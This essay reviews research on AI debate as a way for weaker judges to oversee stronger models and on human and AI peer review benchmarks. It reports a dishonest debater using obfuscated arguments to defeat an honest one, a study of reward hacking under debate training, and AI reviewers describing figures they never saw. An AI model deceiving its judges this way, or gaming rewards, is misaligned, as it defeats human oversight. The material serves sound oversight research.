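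A limited judge with one untrusted adviser can settle questions whose answers have a short proof, such as whether a maze has an exit. If the judge instead hears two opposed advisers who play perfectly, it can in theory settle much harder questions, such as who wins certain board games from a given position. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply, but the judge has to follow only one line of play because each adviser picks the move most damaging to the other.

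"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

Alice can always answer the judge's questions because she knows her own state after every step. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments for which the honest side lacks such knowledge. The honest side has good reason to believe that such an argument fails, but neither side can find where.

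For example, two debaters might be shown the product of two 300-digit primes, but not the primes themselves. A quick test proves that the product is not prime without revealing a factor. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater supports this by splitting that range into 1,024 parts and claiming that none of them contains a factor.

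Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller of the two primes lies in one of the parts. The honest debater would have to factor the number to say which, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. If the judge keeps asking which half of the argument contains the error, the honest debater can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is.

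In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead. In other disputes, the debater's reasons for doubt may be as hard to check as the original argument. It could then say that there is an error it cannot locate, which is the "not found" answer that a review form should allow. But a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, sound argument, and a weaker judge could not tell the two cases apart.

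*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate between two models. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

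In the example, the estimator knows that one of the 1,024 claims is false but not which one, so it can give each claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. These estimates are fair, so the prover gains nothing on average by challenging a claim at random. To beat them, the prover would have to know which part contains the factor, which means that the debater who made the obfuscated argument now has to solve the hard problem.

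The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. Suppose the number is prime, and an honest prover offers the same argument. All 1,024 claims are now true, but an estimator can still give each a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the claims were independent, these estimates would imply a chance of about 37% that all of them are true. Each estimate is too low by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for the judge to detect. The honest prover would need a different argument, such as a short certificate of primality. Nobody knows how often a true claim in science or philosophy has a stable argument that a model could find.

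### The critic's first message

These results describe what ideal debaters could do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested existing models in debates where the judge was weaker than the debaters but could see the whole problem. In earlier experiments, debate had clearly helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and had helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything.

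In each test, a proposer answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and both could then reply. The judge decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers, which penalizes a judge that gives the same verdict nearly every time.

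The last two columns show how often the judge did checking of its own, among the reviewed cases where its verdict was right.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
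| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, mainly because those instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted incorrect answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed about the same.

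When judges assessed finished work, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings that improved, judges who saw only the answer and that message did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. However, these tasks may not need much narrowing, because a single failing input refutes a program and a critic can often state one immediately. They also leave little room for obfuscated arguments.

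In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which the critic's first message changed the verdict. A program had to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program ruled out only values of *s* below *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave a failing case. For *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the program tries to build a tree even though the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the input and rejected the program.

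In another case, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed at *n* = 0, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection with high confidence. It had written a table that appeared to test this input but relied on a special case that did not exist in the code. A witness helps only if the judge checks it, and this judge could have done so by following a few lines of code.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks objections instead of taking them on trust. With only five pairings, they can't separate these two conditions, because both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. A developer can still measure both conditions on a small labeled sample before relying on a critic.

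They also tried debates about mathematics problems graded only on the final answer, but found these unsuitable because models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. Showing that a step was false therefore did not show that the answer was wrong. Yue and Qu's critic had the same problem in geometry. A judge who has to rule on the answer needs objections that bear on whether it is correct.

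Later messages may matter more when debates supply the reward in training, a case Elasky and colleagues did not test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training with a judge that saw the solver's answer alone, the answer and a critique, or the answer, a critique and a rebuttal. Adding the rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker. Training with a weakened judge and a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. This is probably because a critic can easily sway a weak judge, so the judge benefits from seeing why an objection might be wrong.

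## Peer review by people and by AI

Scientific peer review resembles these debates. Reviewers criticize a paper, the authors reply, and an editor who may know less about the subject than either side decides whether to publish it. Long before language models could write reviews, researchers ran experiments to measure how many faults human reviewers find. The results provide a baseline for judging AI reviewers.

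### Errors planted for human reviewers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. A few noticed four or five, and many noticed none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures changed the number found.

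However, reviewers who didn't know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.3 to 1.0) is also consistent with a much smaller effect. Knowing the names seems to have influenced reviewers' recommendations but not the faults they reported.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial of whether training helps. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. They asked each reviewer to assess three papers in turn, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. They most often noticed a biased method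 of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

Both trained groups found more major errors than the control group soon after training, but ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training "may slightly improve" the detection of errors.

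These studies measure only recall, so they would not show whether a reviewer who mentioned two planted errors also made ten mistaken complaints. The low figures may also make reviewers look less able than they were. Someone who finds that a trial assigned its patients in a biased way already has sufficient reason to reject the paper, and may not bother to list the other eight errors, even though an author who wants to repair the paper needs to know about all of them.

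### Linking a criticism to the claim it disputes

A reviewer can notice a real fault and still leave the author unsure what is in dispute. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden et al., 2025) examined this in 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected in 2023 and 2024. The study used rejected papers because the exact version the reviewers had read was publicly available only for those.

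The annotators were AI researchers and doctoral students on the project. They worked in three stages:

1. They highlighted each passage of a review that disputed the validity of something the paper claimed. They skipped complaints about unclear writing or missing references.
2. From a list of claims that GPT-4o had extracted from the paper, they chose those that the passage disputed directly, or typed in a claim that the list had missed.
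3. They labeled the weakness by type, rated how subjective it was, and rated how far they agreed with it.

The possible types were insufficient evidence, contradictory evidence, lack of novelty, lack of clarity, a problem with related work, and "other". A weakness could have more than one type.

The annotators found 168 weaknesses and could link 120 of them (71%) to a specific claim. The other 48 appeared to dispute something in the paper, but the annotators couldn't identify which claim. Since Ou and colleagues had selected reviews that used words associated with claims, the share linked to a claim could be lower in ordinary reviews.

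The second stage identifies only the claim that an objection targets. If a weakness in that claim threatens another claim, the rules require linking the objection only to the first. The dataset therefore doesn't record how much of the paper depends on the disputed claim.

Even experts often disagreed about which claims a review disputed. On five reviews that several people annotated, their choices had an average F1 score of 28.5% for exact matches and 45.8% with credit for similar wording. The table shows agreement on the types of weakness, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The last two columns cover the main set of reviews and compare OpenAI's o1, the best of the four models overall at this task, with a single expert.

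| Type of weakness | Experts with one another | o1, shown the reviewer's criticism | o1, working from the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 77.6 | 94.9 | 12.8 |
| Related work | 52.4 | 43.9 | −5.4 |
| Insufficient evidence | 44.6 | 70.6 | 8.7 |
| Contradictory evidence | 17.9 | 51.0 | 6.6 |
| Clarity | 0.0 | 49.8 | −4.3 |

Ou and colleagues report that some annotators disagreed about how to distinguish insufficient from contradictory evidence. This distinction is close to Pollock's between undercutting and rebutting. If trained readers can't tell whether a reviewer means that a claim is unsupported or false, the author probably can't either. Agreement was also below 20 on whether a criticism was well founded, so one reviewer's criticism is an unreliable standard for scoring another's.

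The models did well when they only had to classify a criticism that a person had written. Reviewers often use words such as "novel" or "convincing", which make the type of criticism easy to recognize. But all four models were worse than the average expert at finding the claim that a criticism disputed.

The models did worst when they had to write a criticism. Given a claim that a human reviewer had disputed, o1 identified the same problem 8.7% of the time and a similar one 8.0% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A different criticism can still be correct, but many were generic, such as a complaint that the paper lacks "precise evidence" for a claim. Some models denied that the paper discussed the claim. The prompt always asked for a weakness, so the test could not show whether a model would accept a sound claim.

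Human reviewers seldom make the same points as one another, so a model's failure to match one reviewer is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Among 19,901 pairs of points by different human reviewers, only 0.5% had the same target, criticism and evidence. Two reviewers who make ten points each produce 100 pairs of points, so at that rate they would share about half a point on average.

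The four models that Ou and colleagues tested are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The disagreement among experts is a more lasting problem, because even a better model would need an agreed standard to meet.

### Asking reviewers to be specific

Ou and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite 20 human criticisms to make them more specific. Two judges compared each pair without knowing which version was the original. The judges saw no difference in more than 70% of comparisons for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. The judges preferred its version in 30% of comparisons and the original in 7.5%, but the model changed the meaning in another 17.5%.

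Some rewrites made the criticism harder to use. One reviewer cited line 78 of a paper and asked for a significance test before the authors called a lower score underperformance. GPT-4o made the request more formal but dropped the line number. The model could make the sentence sound more precise, but it had no access to what else the reviewer had in mind.

Reviewers can be asked to clarify their vague comments. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, in *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*. Their system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately sent the reviewers suggestions. It looked for vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. If a reviewer had written only that the experiments were insufficient, the system might suggest naming the missing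 experiment. Automatic tests blocked suggestions that seemed unreliable, and reviewers could ignore the rest.

About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions changed their reviews, and together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers were also longer in the group that received suggestions.

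The random assignment makes the effect on discussions fairly convincing. The comparison of old and new reviews is weaker evidence, since it covers only reviewers who chose to revise. It also measured whether a review was informative, and a specific objection can be informative but wrong. Still, a specific objection is easier for the author to refute, which may be one reason the discussions grew. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, a survey otherwise skeptical of AI reviews, Li (2026) accepts that this kind of feedback helps.

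This use of AI avoids much of the risk of invented faults because the model only has to flag when a human reviewer's objection lacks a target or a reason, not find faults in the paper itself. The reviewer then supplies what is missing or realizes that the objection had no basis.

### AI reviewers tested on known errors

To test whether a model can find faults on its own, researchers need papers whose errors are already known. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. SPOT counts an error as found only if the model gives the right location and a second model matches its description to the known error.

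OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. In four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model on most tasks, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

At these rates, o3 reported roughly 315 errors in the 83 papers and matched about 19 of the 91 on the list. When calculating precision, SPOT counts every other report as false, including any real mistake that the paper's authors had not acknowledged. After experts examined some of the reports, Son and colleagues considered such cases very unlikely, so most of o3's extra objections were probably wrong. But the rule would also penalize a much better reviewer for any unacknowledged mistakes it correctly identified.

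A second early benchmark, *FLAWS* (2025), used errors that a language model had planted in published papers to undermine their main claims. Models could name up to ten suspicious passages. The best model, GPT-5, included the planted error in its list 39.1% of the time. Since each paper had one planted error, at least nine of any ten guesses had to miss it, and the score does not measure whether those other guesses were sensible objections.

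The results improved when people checked the objections directly. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at three leading AI venues. One copy of the model looked for mistakes with a definite right answer, such as faulty derivations, miscalculated tables and claims that contradict the reported results. A second copy rechecked each reported mistake and removed those it judged to be wrongly flagged. Both had instructions to ignore novelty, importance and writing quality.

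The researchers then checked all 316 objections the system had made to 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, for a precision of 83.2%. High precision was easier to reach because nearly every paper contained a mistake. The system flagged at least one in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers.

Two of the checker's objections show its level of detail. In one paper, the authors wrote that they had used the first 15 million of a dataset's 30 million entries. The checker gave the page and paragraph and pointed out that the dataset has about 0.3 million entries. In another, the authors stated a theorem that a certain method gives different networks different numerical summaries. In the proof, they assumed that two networks with the same summary must have the same nodes at their ends. The checker objected that they could infer only the collection of values at the end nodes from the summary, not which nodes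 have them.

The confirmed mistakes also allow a rough test of whether an AI reviewer can judge severity. Bianchi and colleagues called a mistake substantive if it could change a result, alter how readers interpret it, or seriously confuse them.

| | People judged it substantive | People judged it minor |
|---|---|---|
| Checker labeled it substantive | 62 | 14 |
| Checker labeled it minor | 24 | 163 |

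When the checker called a real mistake substantive, people agreed 82% of the time. But it labeled 24 of the 86 substantive mistakes as minor, so an author who read only the items marked substantive would have missed 28% of the substantive mistakes. Only 86 of the original 316 objections (27%) were both real and substantive. Precision is therefore 83% if true but minor objections count as successes, and 27% if they don't.

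These figures are limited because the researchers confirmed the mistakes themselves and drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already reported something substantive. To estimate recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had helped write, and the checker found 60% of the errors.

The study also shows how much SPOT's scoring rule matters. The 60 papers contained an average of 4.4 confirmed mistakes each. If SPOT's papers were similar, a perfect reviewer would report about 364 real mistakes but get credit for only 91, so its precision would be 25% even though every objection was correct. The maximum precision could well be higher, because the two collections cover different fields and the 60 papers may have had more mistakes than most. An incomplete list of errors can still be used to estimate recall fairly on the errors it contains, but not precision.

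### Planted errors and errors that led to withdrawal

Results on the two kinds of test differ widely, even for the same reviewer. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Beyond Imitation*. They had a model graph the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 AI papers, with links showing which ones support which. A language model then rewrote passages at different distances from the papers' main claims to contradict the original text, producing 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction in each.

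Their own reviewer reads a paper three times, first for an outline, then for detailed notes, and finally to write the review. When it wrote four reviews of each paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions inserted into main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of that lead came from using a better underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised the acknowledged problem 16.1% of the time by a strict standard and 26.1% by a looser one.

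Teo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that planted text can read unnaturally. In an audit of 50 contradictions, human raters thought 34% did not fit the sentences around them. The second is that most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the review systems had been designed for machine learning papers.

A deeper reason is probably that a planted error usually conflicts with the rest of the paper, which still describes the sound version. Suppose a study finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, and someone changes "lowers" to "raises" in one sentence. The table, abstract and conclusion all contradict that sentence, so a careful reader can find the error without knowing any medicine. If the researchers had mixed up the two groups of patients in their data, the table, abstract and conclusion would all give the same wrong result.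 To find that mistake, a reviewer would need to know something that isn't in the paper, or notice that the result is implausible.

When an error leads to withdrawal, the authors missed it, and often their colleagues and reviewers did too. Tests built from such errors leave out everything that people caught before the paper appeared, which is most of what a reviewer would see in a first draft. Planted errors test whether a reviewer reads closely and compares one part of a paper with another, while withdrawn papers test whether it can find what specialists overlooked. A reviewer that scores well on planted errors may still do poorly on withdrawn papers, but it can still be useful to an author with an early draft.

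Withdrawn papers also make poor answer keys for scoped objections. In one case, the authors' note said only that there was a flaw in Lemma 9. The AI review had said that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", particularly the algorithm in Lemma 9. This did not count as a match under the strict standard. Teo and colleagues use the case to justify the looser standard, since the note is vague. But the review doesn't say what is wrong with the lemma either, so nobody can tell from the two texts whether the reviewer found the error or merely distrusted the most complicated part of the proof.

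The graph in *Beyond Imitation* is a promising way to record what an objection affects, but distance from the main claim is only a rough guide to severity. A lemma five links away may support everything in the paper, while a claim one link away may be only one of several independent reasons for the main claim. Detection fell as distance increased, which Teo and colleagues take as a sign that the measure works. It may also have fallen because authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, which makes contradictions of those claims easy to spot.

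Current models find many more planted errors than human reviewers did in the older experiments, although the papers and errors are too different for a direct comparison. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Deleting information this way makes no sentence false, so a reviewer that checks sentences one at a time has nothing to object to. CLAIMCHECK excludes omissions because no claim in the paper can serve as the target. A reviewer can object to an omission by stating what is missing and which conclusion needs it, but it has to know what a complete paper would contain.

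*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is designed to measure false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The benchmark plants 357 errors of three levels of severity in 30 recent papers and has each AI reviewer read both the altered and unaltered copies. Objections to the unaltered copies count as false alarms. This is a better test than counting detections alone, but the study by Bianchi and colleagues suggests that few unaltered papers are free of mistakes, so someone would have to check these objections before treating them all as false.

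*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test, in which AI reviewers failed to detect verified errors, gave inflated scores, and described figures they had not received. Adding the figures made the models worse at finding errors but slightly raised the scores they gave.

### What eight models still miss

Litvak's result suggests a simple remedy, combining objections from several models. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different developers on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, and compared the AI reviews with the original human reviews. Even with all eight reviews combined, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised.

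The scores had a similar problem. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human would. But a panel of eight was worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models tended to misjudge the same papers in the same direction. Their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average score is as good as that of

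n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. Eight reviewers are worth 3.0 if *r* is about 0.24, and 2.4 if it is about 0.33. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be worth no more than about four reviewers in the first case and three in the second. Human errors are also somewhat correlated, so these values of *r* are only illustrative, but adding more models of the same kind would clearly bring little.

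Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform. None both made the panel's judgments independent and improved its scores.

In another experiment, nine AI systems decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading the human ones. This comparison favors the human reviews because the conference based its decisions on them. If it rejected a paper over a reviewer's mistaken complaint and the nine systems accepted it, the disagreement would count against AI reviews that didn't make the mistake.

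The 33% to 47% figure has the same limitation. It is measured against a list of human criticisms, so a valid point that only a model raised doesn't count. Such points certainly exist, since the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed were all in papers that had passed human review. Some of the human criticisms must also have been wrong or trivial, given how little the CLAIMCHECK annotators agreed about which ones were well founded. The figure is therefore good evidence that AI panels and people notice different things, but it doesn't show how many important faults the panels missed.

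Human and AI reviewers seem to differ partly because they consider different things weaknesses. When Teo and colleagues sorted criticisms by subject, human reviewers emphasized novelty and clear communication more, while their AI reviewer emphasized validity more. This would also explain why combining models worked so well for Litvak and less well for Wei and colleagues, since Litvak's planted errors were definite faults, whereas many human criticisms are judgments about what a paper contributes.

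Direct comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. AI did better on every measure in King and Worthington's own experiments, but the two recent studies they cite disagree. In one, which covered 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which reviews were written by AI, and they scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

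Li doubts King and Worthington's conclusion because one of their judges was itself an AI model, and because the former editors who also judged had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Li also objects that most journals expect authors to answer every comment, and has seen an AI review with more than 30 of them. Authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer their AI reviews, and Li found no study of what happens when authors do. A minor comment that takes ten seconds to ignore could take an hour to answer formally, so the same rate of nitpicks would do far more harm where authors must answer.

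### Why editors still need a verdict

Someone has to decide which of those comments the authors must address and whether to publish the paper. A journal with 1,000 submissions and room for 100 papers must choose which to publish as well as list objections to each. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can help improve papers but argues that an accountable editor must still decide what to publish, with human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

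The best argument for an overall verdict is that importance can't be reduced to a list of faulty steps. If a study measured the pencils in one office with excellent instruments and correct statistics, a reviewer could find no claim to dispute, and a journal would still be right to reject it. Conversely, a paper that presents a new method may deserve publication despite a gap in one of its proofs, because other researchers can use the method while someone repairs the proof. Bianchi and colleagues excluded novelty and importance from their checker because these have no clear right answer, so their precision figure covers only part of what an editor has to weigh.

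A verdict also depends on how a journal weighs different considerations, which a list of objections does not include, however precise the objections are. Two editors might agree on every fault in a paper and on how much each one matters, yet reach different decisions because one journal values reliability and the other values new ideas.

The verdict can still be narrow. An editor can write, "We found no errors, but the result is too small an advance for this journal." The authors then know they can send the same paper elsewhere. If the editor writes only that the paper is "not suitable for publication", they may spend months redoing an experiment that nobody disputed. The editor can also give specific reasons for a judgment of importance, such as an earlier paper that already contains most of the result. The authors can dispute that, as they could dispute a claim about a faulty step.

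It also helps to have one person or system raise the objections and another give the verdict. An AI reviewer that gives no score or recommendation, like the one at AAAI-26, doesn't have to justify a rejection, so it has less reason to exaggerate a small fault.

The life-sciences journal eLife went further in 2023 and stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. It publishes every paper it sends out for review, together with the reviews and a short assessment by the editors and reviewers. The assessment uses one set of terms for the importance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and another for the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". The editors and reviewers can therefore describe a paper as important but incompletely supported, or as sound but of interest to few people. They can also call the evidence convincing for one claim and incomplete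 for another. The authors decide whether to revise the paper.

eLife's system answers much of the case for verdicts without hiding the reasons in a single decision. But funders and universities, which have long used acceptance by a journal as a shortcut for judging research, have to read the assessment instead. The journal also can't review everything it receives, so its editors still make a yes-or-no decision about whether to send each paper out for review. That decision now comes before anyone has reviewed the paper in detail.

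## Arguments without an answer key

A reviewer who suspects a mistake in a scientific paper can often recalculate a table or check a dataset. But philosophers can't look up whether utilitarianism is true, and they have no agreed method for finding out. Much of strategy is similar, because a plan for a situation that has never arisen has no track record.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls these conceptual questions and argues that people can grade arguments about them even when they can't settle the questions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and Bob objects that it struggles when that total is infinite. Both sides can agree that this is a solid technical point, but less central than the objection that utilitarianism often conflicts with moral intuition. They can also agree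 that Bob's objection would hardly matter if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases.

The version of the dataset they describe contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, called positions. It is not public, though researchers can request access. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes for a short one. Five other people also rated some. The raters did not see who or what had written a critique, though they could often guess. They gave each critique seven ratings from 0 to 1.

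| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the disputed claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument (0 is best) |
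| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

A critique can rate well on strength and badly on centrality. Suppose a position argues that AI systems can remember everything and are therefore potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that a perfect memory doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and gives a convincing example of a harmless one. This critique's strength is fairly high because the example refutes the claim it attacks, but its centrality is very low because the position never made that claim.

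### Calculating centrality and strength

The rubric, the written guide for raters, includes a numerical example of centrality. The position is that X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either one would make Z true. Z then fails only if both fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If a critic refutes X, only Y supports Z, and the probability of Z falls to 50%. This is a drop of 25 of the original 75 percentage points, so the critique has a centrality of one third.

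The centrality of an objection to X depends on how much the argument for Z relies on X. If the author is certain of Y and mentions X only as a minor fallback, refuting X barely weakens the argument, so the centrality is close to 0. An objection to both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because Z has no other support.

Strength is also a proportional drop, but in the probability of X. If the critique only halves that probability, from 50% to 25%, its strength is 0.5. The probability of Z then falls by one sixth, from 75% to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Centrality times strength, ⅓ × 0.5, is also one sixth, so the product estimates how much of the position the critique removes.

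A critic can't raise either rating by sounding more certain. "X may be false" and "X is false" count as attacks on the same claim, and they have the same strength if the reasons given are the same. The two ratings therefore don't show whether a critic rebuts a claim or only undercuts its support, although an overconfident statement can lower the correctness rating.

### Why the raters use only the product

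Raters often could not separate centrality from strength because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, critics "rarely state exactly which claims they attack or aim to establish." Suppose a critic says a voting system is bad because it fails a test that the critic wrongly considers important. If the target is the claim that the system passes every important test, centrality is high and strength is low, but if the target is only the claim that it passes this particular test, the reverse is true. The product of centrality and strength is similar either way, so the researchers compare raters and models only on that product.

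One of their published examples concerns approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The position is that this system is simple, reduces vote splitting between similar candidates, encourages a wider field, and lets voters express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. The critique is an objection to the last claim. Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C, so the most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. According to the critique, this vote is still honest, but she has to think strategically to choose it.

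Four people rated this critique. The last column multiplies their two ratings.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Cooper and Finnveden disagree considerably on both ratings but almost agree on their product. They may have had different claims in mind. Alice's dilemma comes close to refuting the narrow claim that voters never need to think strategically. It does less to weaken the broader claim that approval voting lets people express what they want, and that claim matters more to the position.

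The critic could have settled this with a statement of scope:

> I dispute only the claim that approval voting spares voters from thinking strategically. I do not dispute that the system is simple, that it reduces vote splitting, or that Alice's vote is honest.

Raters would then judge strength by whether Alice's dilemma refutes that one claim, and centrality by how much of the case for approval voting depends on the claim. They might still disagree about centrality, but they would be disagreeing about voting systems rather than about what the critic meant. Researchers could test this by having experts rate the same critiques with and without a stated scope, to see whether stating the scope brings the experts' ratings closer together.

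A rater also has to work out what a position concludes and how, so the position's author can help too by stating both clearly. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura, in which each argument includes its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. A critic can object to that claim separately from the premises.

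### What the ratings reward

The rubric penalizes vagueness. A critique that says only that a position "does not justify its claims" should get a strength of 0. Calling one particular claim unjustified scores only slightly higher, unless the claim is obviously suspect. If a position has two plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one on which the critique does worse, so a critic can't score well just by choosing the reading that is easier to attack.

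It does much less to discourage a critic from adding bad objections to a good one. Suppose a critic refutes X in the example above and also attacks Y without success. The attack now covers everything that supports Z, so the centrality rises from one third to 1, but the strength falls from 1 to one third, so the product doesn't change. Even a critique with nine bad arguments and one good one should generally get the same product as the good argument alone.

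The bad arguments do lower the correctness rating and can lower the overall rating. The rubric suggests that a perfect refutation might earn only 0.5 overall if it is buried in a rambling critique full of errors. But the guidance for the overall rating doesn't mention keeping to one issue.

Cooper and colleagues score an AI judge, a model that rates critiques, by how far its ratings are from an expert's. For a reasonably clear critique, the loss is

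0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two ratings. A judge that mistakes a scattered critique for a perfectly focused one, and gets everything else right, loses 0.05 out of a possible 1. The researchers' other measure uses only the overall rating. So does the score on the current public leaderboard, which Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Narrowness no longer counts there at all, except where it happens to affect the overall rating.

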